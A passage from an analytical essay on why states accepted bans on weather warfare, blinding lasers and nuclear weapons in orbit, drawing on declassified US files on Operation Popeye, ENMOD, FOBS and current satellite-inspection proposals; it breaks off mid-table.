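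Even a state with a working programme gives up something of value under a ban only if somebody in its armed forces wanted the weapon and had no substitute that did the job as well.

### Rainmaking over the Ho Chi Minh trail

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam moved troops and supplies south through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of mostly unpaved roads. Every summer the monsoon turned the roads to mud and traffic fell sharply. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed making the wet season longer.

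The operation used cloud seeding. An aircraft crew finds the rising air inside a cloud and drops cartridges that burn and release silver iodide or lead iodide. The particles make very cold water droplets freeze, which gives off heat, so the air rises faster and draws in more moist air from below. The cloud grows, then collapses as rain. Army Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster explained this to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in a top secret briefing in March 1974. Most of the known figures about the operation come from that briefing.

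In a trial over Laos in October 1966, crews seeded clouds 56 times, and more than 85 per cent of the clouds reacted as hoped. The American commander in the Pacific reported that seeding could be a "valuable tactical weapon". Operation Popeye began on 20 March 1967 and ran every rainy season until 5 July 1972. The Air Force flew 2,602 sorties from Thailand and used 47,409 cartridges, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. The Air Force needed only five aircraft, which also had other duties, and logged the flights as routine reconnaissance.

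Nobody could establish how much rain this added. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated an increase of up to 30 per cent in limited areas. It had too few ground stations to measure the rain, so it based the estimate on the number of cartridges used and the physical properties of the air. Crews could usually seed every suitable cloud in a drainage basin, which left few untreated clouds for comparison.

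Traffic counts were no clearer. Sensors in eastern Laos picked up more than 9,000 supply movements a week at the beginning of April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the monsoon alone would have cut the traffic. Two of the steepest weekly falls came in June, one during the month's heaviest seeding and the other during a typhoon. The crews judged that 1,275 of the 1,391 seeding cartridges they dropped in June had worked. The Air Force counted 329 cases in which the extra rain should have reached a stretch of road, and reconnaissance confirmed significant water damage in 46 of them.

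Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, told the senators that seeding might have added two inches of rain, about a tenth, to the 21 that would have fallen anyway, and that he wouldn't have noticed the difference from the ground. Soyster believed that the extra rain had helped to slow supplies, but he called the results "limited and unverifiable". He said the military had kept going because the programme seemed to help and cost little.

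Commanders evidently wanted Popeye enough to continue it for more than five years, but a cheap programme can continue with little support. The seeding over North Vietnam stopped when President Johnson halted the bombing there in November 1968, and it did not resume when the bombing later did.

### Leaks, denials and the end of the flights

The Pentagon guarded Popeye more closely than it guarded the bombing. About 1,400 people had clearance over the six years, but not Doolin or anyone at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. As far as Doolin knew, nobody had told the government of Thailand either. Doolin first heard of the operation from a newspaper column by Jack Anderson, who disclosed it in March 1971.

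Senator Claiborne Pell then spent three months asking the Pentagon about it. John Foster, its director of research, replied that the information was classified, and Pell published the whole correspondence, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*. Foster "respectfully and regretfully" declined to say more in his letter, which the Texas Observer (1972) quoted. Two months after Pell published the letters, he and 13 other senators introduced a resolution against geophysical warfare and the research behind it.

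In April 1972 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told a Senate committee that the United States had never engaged in weather modification over North Vietnam. In January 1974 he wrote to the committee's chairman that he had just learned of weather modification flights there in 1967 and 1968. The Pentagon refused to let the committee publish the letter. Pell's subcommittee got its full briefing on 20 March 1974, and the transcript came out two months later.

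The flights had ended by then, possibly because of publicity. Seymour Hersh described the rainmaking in the *New York Times* on 3 July 1972, and the Air Force flew its last mission two days later, with months of the rainy season still to go. The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, reports that the State Department had approved Popeye only provisionally, on the understanding that it would end if it became legally or politically controversial. If the flights ended for that reason, embarrassment stopped American rainmaking four years before there was a treaty text. But the United States was also withdrawing from the war, and nobody at the 1974 briefing explained why the flights stopped when they did.

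That same July, the United States renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it became possible, as the Federation of American Scientists records. The concession was small because climate modification meant changing long-term conditions over a region, which no one knew how to do, and the promise did not cover rainmaking. Two months earlier, President Nixon had put off any decision on military weather modification.

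### What officials thought they were giving up

Declassified American files from 1972 to 1974 are unusually direct evidence of what a government wanted before it signed a ban. They mostly support the view that the United States gave up little by signing ENMOD.

In February 1972 an interagency committee told Nixon that weather weapons were worth keeping if there was convincing evidence that national security required them. Without such evidence, most members favoured considering a proposal for a ban. The Defense Department disagreed. It also refused to show the committee its data from Southeast Asia, so the committee had to judge the weapons' value without seeing how they had performed.

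Herman Pollack, who ran the State Department's science office, argued against Pell's resolution at a hearing in July 1972, but a year later he no longer believed the argument. In *Action Memorandum* (1973), he told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the official position did not answer Pell's case for outlawing these techniques before anyone developed them. The position was also inconsistent with the department's own view that physical constraints "severely limited" the military value of weather modification.

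The military's assessment was hardly more enthusiastic. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense* (1974) described the state of the art as "minimal" even for modifying fog and rain, where techniques were most advanced. The department's only two operational weather programmes cleared fog. The paper also listed ways to fight in bad weather without changing it, such as radar bombing, infrared sensors and all-weather weapons. None of these could make an enemy's road muddy, but the Air Force could bomb the road instead. The department still wanted research to continue, in case another country surprised it.

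Guhin, in *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* (1974), explained why rainmaking was only a "weapon of opportunity". A commander needed a moment when rain would help, suitable clouds in the right place and seeding aircraft nearby, and the first two would coincide only by luck. Guhin set out three choices for the government:

- accept no limits;
- ban techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects;
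- ban every hostile use.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits but said the middle option would not seriously damage the country's military posture. The defense secretary's office recommended the middle option. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted the full ban.

Senior officials discussed the choice on 28 August 1974. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*, Kissinger kept asking what the middle option would forbid. Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department answered that it covered things like earthquakes and tidal waves, and that the United States lacked the technology for most of them. When somebody said that they could create earthquakes, an arms control official added that the enemy would first have to move onto the fault. Fred Iklé, who had asked in 1961 what should follow the detection of a breach, was there as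 head of the arms control agency. Kissinger gave a discouraging answer to that question when he said that in a major war the United States would have to reassess its position, and that he thought the Soviet Union would too.

Kissinger recommended the middle option to President Ford as the opening position, and Ford approved it. In the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1974), he admitted that critics would accuse the government of banning everything except what it knew how to do and had done. He did not think the military case for keeping rain and fog modification was very strong. But he saw an advantage in leaving it out of the ban, because small tactical uses might escape detection, while people would probably notice a steered hurricane.

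So the Pentagon did want something, though not strongly, and the government wrote the American position so that the Pentagon could keep it. The files do not show that any official fought for the techniques ENMOD most clearly forbids.

### What the threshold leaves legal

ENMOD covers only techniques whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Guhin expected a limit of this kind to rule out steering storms, triggering earthquakes and "continuous and extended precipitation modification", but allow local changes to rain and fog. During the General Assembly session that approved the text in December 1976, the United States said that the convention permitted no hostile use of environmental modification to produce earthquakes, tidal waves or cyclones (Ford Library, 1977). It considered these so destructive that they would always meet the threshold.

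It is harder to say whether Popeye would be legal under ENMOD. Soyster told the senators that a seeded storm usually lasted about half an hour and could, in ideal conditions, reach 20 miles across. A circle of that size covers about 800 square kilometres, and the negotiators defined "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres. The operation also aimed to keep the ground soaked for longer than a normal season. But a government could argue that each storm was a separate event, that the year's rainfall stayed within its natural range, and that mud is not "destruction, damage or injury". It would have more difficulty defending the landslides and washed-out river crossings that Popeye was meant to cause. Kissinger and Guhin both wrote as if the limit would still allow rainmaking like that in Southeast Asia, although Guhin's phrase about extended rainfall seems to describe it.

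A smaller version would almost certainly be legal. According to UNODA, some governments tried to clarify or remove the threshold during the negotiations and again at the review conferences, but they never reached consensus.

One can also argue that a wider ban would have been a mistake. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified to Pell's subcommittee, thought that making rain over civilians was more humane than bombing them, and he did not expect armies to give up clearing fog from airfields. Doolin agreed about the rain, saying that if an enemy wanted to stop him from reaching a place, he would rather face a rainstorm than "a bunch of bombs".

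Jarose (2024), in *A Sleeping Giant*, argues for a broader reading of ENMOD's existing text, under which burning, poisoning and moving earth can count as environmental modification. On the common reading, using a scientific technique to trigger a volcano would be a breach, but bombing a mountainside to start a landslide would not, even if the damage were the same. The lawyer Laura Edgerton concluded that ENMOD did not apply when Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, because Iraq was not trying to manipulate a natural process. In any case, Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it.

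Accusations of weather warfare have continued, mostly without evidence. Pell asked in 1974 whether the United States had tampered with the weather over Cuba, and Doolin said it had not. In 2018 an Iranian general accused Israel of interfering with Iran's clouds, and the head of forecasting at Iran's weather service replied that no country could steal clouds or snow. Iran has never ratified ENMOD and Israel has never joined, so neither could have used the treaty's complaints procedure. No accusation is known to have led to a formal complaint.

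*Environmental modification ban faithfully observed, states parties declare* reports that the parties have affirmed that they "faithfully observed" the convention, but a state that had secretly seeded clouds would have said the same. Guhin thought scattered rainmaking was unlikely to be detected, and that repeated or large-scale operations were more likely to be noticed. The absence of reported violations since 1978 is therefore decent evidence that nobody has run another years-long operation like Popeye, but poor evidence about anything smaller.

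### Lasers that were nearly ready

The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy sight. A soldier looking through binoculars or a gun sight is in more danger, because the lenses gather more of the light. A fairly small device can therefore injure eyes from far away.

Britain took a laser to war in 1982, thirteen years before the ban. In a January 1983 letter, released thirty years later, Defence Secretary Michael Heseltine told Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that the navy had rushed the laser to the Falklands to dazzle low-flying Argentine pilots. The navy had not used it in action.

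The American programmes were further along by the early 1990s. The Army sent two prototypes of Stingray, a laser mounted on an armoured vehicle, to the Gulf in 1991 but did not fire them. By 1995 it was about to start limited production of the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser powered by a battery pack. Officially, both were for finding and disabling enemy optical equipment, but critics pointed out that someone was often looking through that equipment and could be blinded.

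China's state arms company Norinco marketed its laser more openly. In 1995 it offered the tripod-mounted ZM-87 at arms fairs, advertising that it could injure eyes at two to three kilometres. Norinco reportedly made about 22 before production stopped around 2000. In 2003 somebody in North Korea shone a laser at two American helicopters near the border, and American officials suspected it was a ZM-87.

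Blinding lasers had makers, budgets and at least one willing seller, but no combat record, so nobody could know how useful they would be. Operation Popeye, the weather warfare case, ran for years with very little demonstrated benefit.

### Why armed forces agreed to the laser ban

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, but most governments regarded the idea as science fiction. The Red Cross then held four meetings of military, legal and medical experts between 1989 and 1991, and later ran a campaign in which it compared lasers to poison gas. Human Rights Watch investigated the American programmes and lobbied in Washington. After two kinds of laser weapon went on public sale early in 1995, officials found it harder to call the danger remote.

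The Pentagon changed its position shortly before the conference that adopted the protocol. Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and supported negotiations. The Army had cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System by the time governments adopted the protocol. The United States did not join the protocol until 2009.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) reports that self-interest persuaded armed forces to accept a ban on blinding lasers. The Red Cross expected a mass-produced blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so terrorists and poorer armies would soon have them. The report of the 1991 expert meeting estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Armed forces concluded that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. The United States had a lot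 to lose if the weapon spread, because it depends heavily on pilots.

This is a better explanation of why states signed than of why they have kept their word. A state that prefers a world without blinding lasers could still gain by being the only one with them. That gain was probably small because an army can shoot a soldier it can see, and it can still use lasers against his equipment. The United States told the conference that it would go along with the ban only if it could keep lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices. European governments and Japan also wanted their other military lasers protected.

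The Pentagon had secured much the same thing in the ENMOD talks, where it kept the option of altering local rain and fog. It gave up more with lasers, because it cancelled a weapon it was about to buy. It would be odd for production to have been so close if the Army had already lost interest. The lobbying and the embarrassment seem to have mattered, though few commanders had any reason to regard the weapon as essential.

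Human Rights Watch says that blinding lasers have never been "produced or used in armed conflict", and suggests that stigma may be part of the reason. Reports about the ZM-87 make the first claim doubtful. The organisation was promoting a similar ban on autonomous weapons, so it had a reason to present the laser ban as a complete success. Still, nobody has shown that any army has deliberately blinded soldiers with lasers since 1995, and the victims would be difficult to hide in a war.

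### Dazzlers and lasers pointed at aircraft

The protocol leaves dazzlers legal. These lasers are meant to overwhelm a person's sight for a moment, as headlights do at night. American troops used green ones at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers who came too close. The US Navy has also fitted destroyers with ODIN, a system that dazzles the sensors on drones.

Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance. A beam that is harmless at several hundred metres may burn the retina at twenty. Power, exposure time and whether the victim is using binoculars also matter, so a laser whose design is legal can still blind someone.

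Governments have complained repeatedly about lasers aimed at their crews:

- In February 2022 Australia reported that a Chinese warship had shone a laser at one of its maritime patrol aircraft north of Australia. China disputed the account.
- In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of using a military-grade laser against one of its vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, and said that crew members had been temporarily blinded. China said that its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a green pointer to measure distance and speed.
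- In July 2025 Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador. It said that a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft taking part in a European Union mission in the Red Sea. China denied it.
- In November 2025 Britain said that the Russian ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at the pilots of a British aircraft that was tracking it north of Scotland. Russia rejected Britain's complaints about the ship.

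None of the four governments reported lasting eye damage. Earlier, in 2018, the United States said lasers from near China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two of its pilots, and China denied that too.

China and Russia are parties to the protocol, but these incidents probably did not breach it. The protocol bans only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, roughly vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Temporary dazzling does not meet that definition, and incidental blinding is exempt. The protocol is also part of a convention on armed conflict, so on the usual reading its ban on use does not apply to ships and aircraft that meet in peacetime. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014, advises crews against using lasers in ways that could harm people,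 but it is not binding.

To prove a breach, an accuser would have to show what the designers intended. An aircrew can record the colour and direction of a beam, and sometimes its strength, but the same readings might come from a range-finder, a dazzler or a weapon built to blind. The accuser would need the device itself, its specifications or somebody who had worked on it. This makes China's explanation in the Philippine case hard to disprove.

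The incidents still strain the ban. If crews get used to aiming lasers at one another, a permanent injury becomes more likely, and the first government accused of causing one will call it an accident. The incidents also suggest that outsiders would soon hear about an actual blinding, since governments have publicised much less serious cases.

### What the bans cost

| | Working programme? | A user who wanted it? | A substitute? |
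|---|---|---|---|
| Rainmaking as a weapon | Yes, from 1967 to 1972 | Yes during the war; by 1974 the Pentagon mainly wanted to keep the option | Bombing the roads |
| Artificial earthquakes, steered hurricanes, climate change | No | No sign of one in the American files | Conventional and nuclear weapons |
| Lasers built to blind | Yes: American prototypes, and some Chinese production reported | The US Army was about to buy some; less is known about demand from commanders | Guns, dazzlers and lasers used against optics |

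ENMOD fits the low-value explanation closely. It most clearly prohibits techniques that nobody could use, and its threshold still allows most of the feasible ones. The laser protocol fits less well, because the United States gave up a weapon it had paid to develop. But the United States had good substitutes, so the sacrifice was probably small.

The American files on weather are fuller than those on lasers, but they have gaps. The editors of the State Department's documentary series could not find the interagency study of May 1974, on which the later papers relied, according to their note on an earlier Kissinger memorandum to Nixon. They also left out the technical annex to the Pentagon's study, which described Soviet and Chinese weather programmes. Guhin mentioned "reasonably good evidence" of secret Soviet military work, particularly on clearing fog and cloud in the Arctic. Russian military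 records could show whether the Soviet Union had a rainmaking weapon in 1977 and whether it gave it up afterwards. On the American side, the order that ended Popeye in July 1972 would show whether it ended because of the press or because the war had changed.

For lasers, the most useful documents would be the Army's budget requests for 1996 and 1997 and the papers behind Perry's decision. If the Army was still asking for production money in the summer of 1995, and its field tests had gone well, the ban took away something it wanted. If the testers had already reported that soldiers found the device heavy, fragile or pointless, the campaign may have ended a program that would have failed anyway. Norinco's order books would also help, because the ZM-87 may have disappeared for lack of customers.

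## Can a breach be seen from outside? Nuclear weapons in orbit

Rainmaking and blinding lasers had so little military value that rivals hardly needed to watch for cheating. Nuclear weapons in orbit are a better test of the idea that bans hold because rivals can see a breach and would respond to it. By the early 1960s both superpowers could build warheads and launch heavy satellites. The Outer Space Treaty gave neither a right to inspect the other's spacecraft in orbit. The usual account is that national technical means, such as each country's own radars and satellites, took the place of inspectors. American records from 1962 to 1967 support only part of that account.

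### Why Washington stopped asking for inspectors

President Eisenhower proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space in 1960 and insisted on verification through the United Nations. President Kennedy gave up that demand, mainly to protect secrets, as Porteous (2025) describes in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*. The United States had begun to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, and inspectors checking its satellites for bombs could also have found the cameras.

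In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (26 May 1962), President Kennedy told the State Department to organise a committee on the American position in the space negotiations. He wanted to keep working for disarmament without restricting or exposing the reconnaissance satellites. The committee included the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites and whose existence was secret until 1992.

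Defense officials on the committee feared that foreign inspectors would learn what the spy satellites could do. They also doubted that inspection would work, because the instruments of the time might fail to detect a small warhead before launch and the United States had no way to find one in orbit. The committee unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose any ban on weapons in space.

Kennedy rejected the advice. In July 1962 he asked "whether our position on insistence on inspection must be maintained on all subjects", and ordered a study of what the United States could detect with its own systems. That month, the American test Starfish Prime set off a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit and left radiation that lasted about five years.

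The Soviet government disliked inspection too. In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of it. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on inspection. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a joint declaration, and in October the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution whose wording later went into Article IV. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the Soviets agreed only on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch.

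The resolution was not legally binding, so the United States had no duty to check that others were honouring it. The question of inspection came up again in the 1966 treaty negotiations, but by then the United States opposed it as firmly as the Soviet Union did. American delegates were told to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

American officials left out inspectors even though their own experts were telling them that they could not see enough without them. This doesn't fit the idea that governments leave out inspectors when they can already see enough. It also casts doubt on Vaynman and Volpe's judgement that the military satellites of the 1960s were easy to distinguish from civilian ones, at least when a satellite might be hiding a warhead. Coe and Vaynman's model does allow an agreement when monitoring is poor, if the weapon is expensive or gives its owner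 little advantage, and American officials ended up making roughly that argument.

### What the United States could see in 1967

The Johnson administration said publicly that it could check compliance with the treaty well enough for national security. But a paper written in September 1966 for General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. Wheeler told the Senate much the same in March 1967. *The Orbital Bombing System* (Thurmond, 1967) quotes him as saying that only "intensified U.S. efforts" to develop means of detection could answer the threat.

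Both men had other reasons to stress the danger. Senator Thurmond wanted a much larger missile defence, and the Chiefs may have hoped that the treaty would help them get money for a planned Air Force space station. But John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, made the same admission in answers he prepared in February 1967 for questions from Congress. He wrote that the United States could detect launches with very high confidence and easily find satellites in low orbits, but that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

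Radar measures where an object is and how fast it is moving, which gives its orbit and reveals any manoeuvre. A good enough camera can show its shape, but neither instrument can show what is inside. A warhead gives off some radiation, but the signal weakens with the square of the distance and has to stand out against the natural radiation in space.

The United States could learn more only by getting close to a satellite, and it had few ways to do so. Its two anti-satellite systems carried nuclear warheads. Program 505 could reach only satellites below 200 nautical miles, about 370 kilometres, and needed five hours to respond. Program 437 needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Either might have destroyed a suspicious satellite, but neither would have shown whether it was armed. The Air Force also had a version of Program 437 designed to photograph satellites, but its capabilities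 were limited and it did not last long.

Program 922 was more promising. Its interceptors would have inspected satellites at close range without carrying a nuclear warhead, and planners considered fitting them with detectors for nuclear material. The program lost its funding as the Vietnam War changed budget priorities, and it never flew a test. The Pentagon pointed out that Gemini astronauts had shown they could meet another spacecraft in orbit. When asked whether it could inspect one, NASA warned that the owner might have booby-trapped it.

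Meanwhile, U.S. government lawyers argued that the treaty did not forbid one state to approach another's satellite to inspect it, as long as the approach did not harmfully interfere with peaceful activities. A bomb in orbit, they said, would not be peaceful. But the United States had almost no equipment for carrying out such an inspection.

Officials still concluded that they could accept the ban. A December 1966 memo argued that a single weapon in space would not upset the strategic balance. A useful orbital force would need many weapons and a large supporting effort, which would be very hard to hide, so the United States would learn of it in time to respond. A later memo to the defense secretary conceded that a few weapons could go undetected but said that a large number would be easy to find.

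In the inequality set out earlier, the gain G and the probability of timely detection p both rise with the number of weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that other states have an independent 3 per cent chance of detecting the weapon on each armed satellite. A single weapon would probably stay secret. With 40, the chance that they detect at least one is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 per cent, and with 100 it is about 95 per cent. The ban needs no inspectors if a state cannot gain much until it has deployed so many weapons that others are likely to notice.

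The reasoning fails if one weapon becomes valuable on its own, or if large numbers of satellites stop looking suspicious. Some officials anticipated this. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in 1963 that unforeseen events might make further assurance desirable, and one of Kennedy's advisers said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit. By October 2026 there were 16,946 payloads in orbit, most of them commercial.

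### A Soviet missile at the edge of the ban

Less than a month after the treaty came into force, the United States announced that the Soviet Union was probably testing a weapon that would travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. The Americans called it the fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. McNamara (1967) explained how it worked in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*. An ordinary intercontinental missile rises to about 800 miles and falls towards its target. The Soviet vehicle would orbit only about 100 miles up and, usually before completing one circuit, fire a rocket engine to slow down and drop out of orbit.

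The low path would keep the weapon below the view of some American early-warning radars, and it could also approach from the south, which they did not cover. The flight could be up to ten minutes shorter than a missile's. Nobody could tell where the warhead would land until the engine fired, about three minutes and 500 miles from the target.

McNamara thought the Soviets gave up a lot for these advantages. A rocket used this way could carry only a fraction of its normal payload, a warhead he put at one to three megatons, and would deliver it much less accurately. The weapon could not reliably destroy missiles in protected silos. It might catch bombers on the ground, and McNamara supposed that the Soviets wanted it for that purpose, because the United States had 500 or 600 bombers. He said that new over-the-horizon radars would restore about 15 minutes of warning. The United States had considered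 building a similar weapon some years earlier and decided against it.

He also told reporters that the tests did not violate the treaty, because the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads in "full orbit". But Article IV does not contain the word "full". Edward Welsh, who ran the government's space council, objected in a memo, arguing that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if somebody brings it down before it does. In his view, a test was legal without a warhead but not with one.

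Spurgeon Keeny, a National Security Council official, agreed that the absence of a warhead was the main point, but he thought the treaty's drafters had meant to outlaw bombs stationed in orbit as a peacetime threat. He saw a weapon that would be launched only in a nuclear war as closer to an ordinary missile. The State Department went further, telling embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be legal if the weapon did not complete an orbit. An official in the West German foreign ministry wondered why Washington had volunteered an opinion.

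American officials said there was no evidence that the Soviet test vehicles carried warheads and no reason to suspect it. This was sensible, since a country testing a new rocket has little to gain from putting a live bomb on it. But it was a judgement about Soviet motives. Nobody had looked inside the vehicles, and no instrument had confirmed that they were unarmed. McNamara assured reporters that the United States would observe a violation if there was one. Five days later Keeny warned that the government had not worked out how to respond to a Soviet vehicle that circled the Earth several times with no sign of whether it was armed.

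National technical means still provided some evidence of what the Soviets were testing. By McNamara's account, American intelligence concluded from the pattern of flights that it was more likely a weapon than a new way of bringing spacecraft home. It reached that view only in the last month or two before the announcement, although the Soviet news agency TASS had boasted two years earlier of an orbital missile that could strike on its first or any later orbit.

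The decision not to call the tests a breach was also political. The Space Review attributes it less to the treaty's wording than to the need for Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A statement that Keeny drafted for use in the Senate warned that vague and unprovable charges would damage the space treaty. Iklé had raised this difficulty, that a government may detect something and still have reasons not to act on it. The precedent still held in 2018, when President Putin presented the Sarmat missile with a video that appeared to show a warhead taking an orbital route, and Washington did not accuse Russia of violating Article IV.

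FOBS partly supports the view that orbital weapons were simply inferior. A reporter asked McNamara whether the Soviets could let the weapon circle the Earth several times before bringing it down. He said they could, but that this would give the United States more warning and a chance to destroy the weapon, and would violate an agreement. The first two disadvantages would have existed without the treaty. He added that a single weapon would be useless against roughly 40 bomber bases. But the Soviets tested an orbital weapon that American planners had rejected, so the two countries evidently placed different values on its ability to surprise.

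### Kosmos 2553 and Sputnik-S

In February 2022 Russia launched a satellite called Kosmos 2553 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where the natural radiation is intense. Russia has described it as a radar satellite and said it would test how radiation affects electronics. American officials replied that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described, according to Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit* (2026). They suspect the satellite is testing parts for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

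The public learned of the suspected weapon in 2024, when Mike Turner, a Republican congressman, issued a warning and officials then declassified some of what they knew, according to Fortune (2025). Putin denied the allegation. Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. The veto raises suspicion but does not prove that Russia has such a weapon.

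Observers on the ground know the height of Kosmos 2553 to within a kilometre or so and have seen it tumble, but they cannot tell from this what is inside. Even if the American suspicion is right, the satellite may carry components but no bomb, and Article IV does not forbid that.

Intelligence agencies have learned more by monitoring Russia's programme than outsiders have by observing the satellite. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that it had followed the project for years but had only recently been able to judge its progress more precisely (Defence Industry Europe, *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia’s counterspace developments and weapons of mass destruction*). In 2026 the agency repeated that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could disable thousands of other satellites (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon,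 US intelligence report finds*).

In November 2026 three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. The satellite had reportedly stood fully built near Moscow for several years, and could be in orbit within 60 days and ready for use soon afterwards. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that the stories variously said Russia "could" launch it, Western services assumed it intended to, and it apparently planned to. They did not give the original wording of the warnings, so readers cannot tell how confident the analysts were.

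A Kremlin spokesman said claims about a Russian nuclear-armed satellite were hardly worth taking seriously (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*, 2026). Germany's space command and foreign intelligence service would neither confirm nor deny them (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit (*What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

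If the German reports are accurate, Western agencies found the weapon while it was still on the ground, before any breach. Photographs probably did not reveal what it contained, so the agencies may have relied on an informant or intercepted messages. In that case, national technical means and human sources could give timely warning of a breach even though radar cannot detect a warhead. But a government that relies on such sources can seldom show its proof to the public, and Russia can keep denying the allegation.

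### One weapon may now be enough

Officials in 1966 were thinking of bombs aimed at targets on the ground, and a single bomb in orbit would have been nearly useless for that. A single weapon aimed at satellites could do far more damage. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) cites an estimate that one explosion would immediately reach about a fifth of the band of low orbits, and that trapped electrons could keep damaging satellites for months or years. Many commercial satellites use cheap electronics with little protection against radiation.

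Large satellite constellations also give states a new reason to want a nuclear weapon in orbit. An enemy with ordinary anti-satellite missiles would have to shoot down thousands of small satellites one at a time, while a nuclear explosion could disable many at once. Soviet and Russian planners have long treated the destruction of American satellites as part of a wider nuclear war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026).

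It is less clear why the weapon would have to be kept in orbit, since a missile launched from the ground could also carry a warhead into space and set it off, as the American interceptors of the 1960s were built to do. Huber suggests that stationing it in orbit might appeal to a state whose enemy had effective missile defences. Thomas González Roberts, who studies space governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Live Science that the weapon made little sense for a country like Russia, which would lose its own satellites. He thought it would appeal more to a state like North Korea.

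On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit. He did not say what they were or how many there were. Nothing suggests that they are nuclear, and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction from Earth orbit, so Meink was not admitting a breach. But his announcement gives rivals more reason to worry about what American satellites carry. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop preparing for war in space.

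### Looking for a warhead from another satellite

Two recent designs try to provide what Program 922 never delivered. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) describes how to check a satellite for a nuclear weapon in the orbit of Kosmos 2553, which lies in the inner Van Allen belt, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons. These protons knock many neutrons out of uranium but very few out of the aluminium and plastics in an ordinary satellite. A thermonuclear weapon has a heavy uranium case, so in this orbit it would steadily emit neutrons without anyone aiming a beam at it.

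The inspecting satellite would carry a detector 30 centimetres square, with two layers that reveal which direction a neutron came from. The number of neutrons it should count is

c = (Y/6) × t × (0.3² / 4πd²) × ε × q

where Y is the number of neutrons the weapon releases in six hours, t is the observation time in hours and d is the distance in metres. The factor ε is the share of arriving neutrons that the detector recognises, and q is the share of the time that it is able to count. Danagoulian puts Y at 91 billion, ε at 0.0054 and q at 0.77. From four kilometres away, about seven neutrons an hour would arrive and the detector would register roughly one in 240 of them. It would collect about five in 7.2 days. The chance of seeing at least one is then 1 − e⁻⁵, or more than 99 per cent, and he calculates that the chance of a false alarm is below 1.1 per cent.

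All of these figures come from simulations, which assume about 95 kilograms of uranium and no shielding. Ten centimetres of polyethylene around the weapon would stop 88 per cent of the neutrons, so the detector would have to be about 90 centimetres square to compensate. Twenty centimetres would require a detector of roughly 1.6 by 1.7 metres. Shielding would also trap heat, which might make a weapon less reliable over several years. Lead or tungsten on board could produce neutrons too, so a positive result would be strong grounds for suspicion but not quite proof.

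The method also depends on the satellite's orbit, because the protons it uses are most plentiful between about 1,800 and 3,700 kilometres up. Most satellites fly much lower, and a state that wanted to avoid this kind of inspection could put its weapon outside that range.

In Huber's design, the inspecting satellite would carry its own radiation source. A laser would accelerate electrons, and light scattered off them would become a narrow beam of high-energy photons. The beam would split some of the uranium or plutonium atoms in a warhead, and the satellite would look for the neutrons released. Huber tested the idea in simulation on the 7,852 Starlink satellites in steady operation in March 2026, as a stand-in for any large constellation where someone might hide a bomb.

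| | Danagoulian | Huber, following the target | Huber, flying past |
|---|---|---|---|
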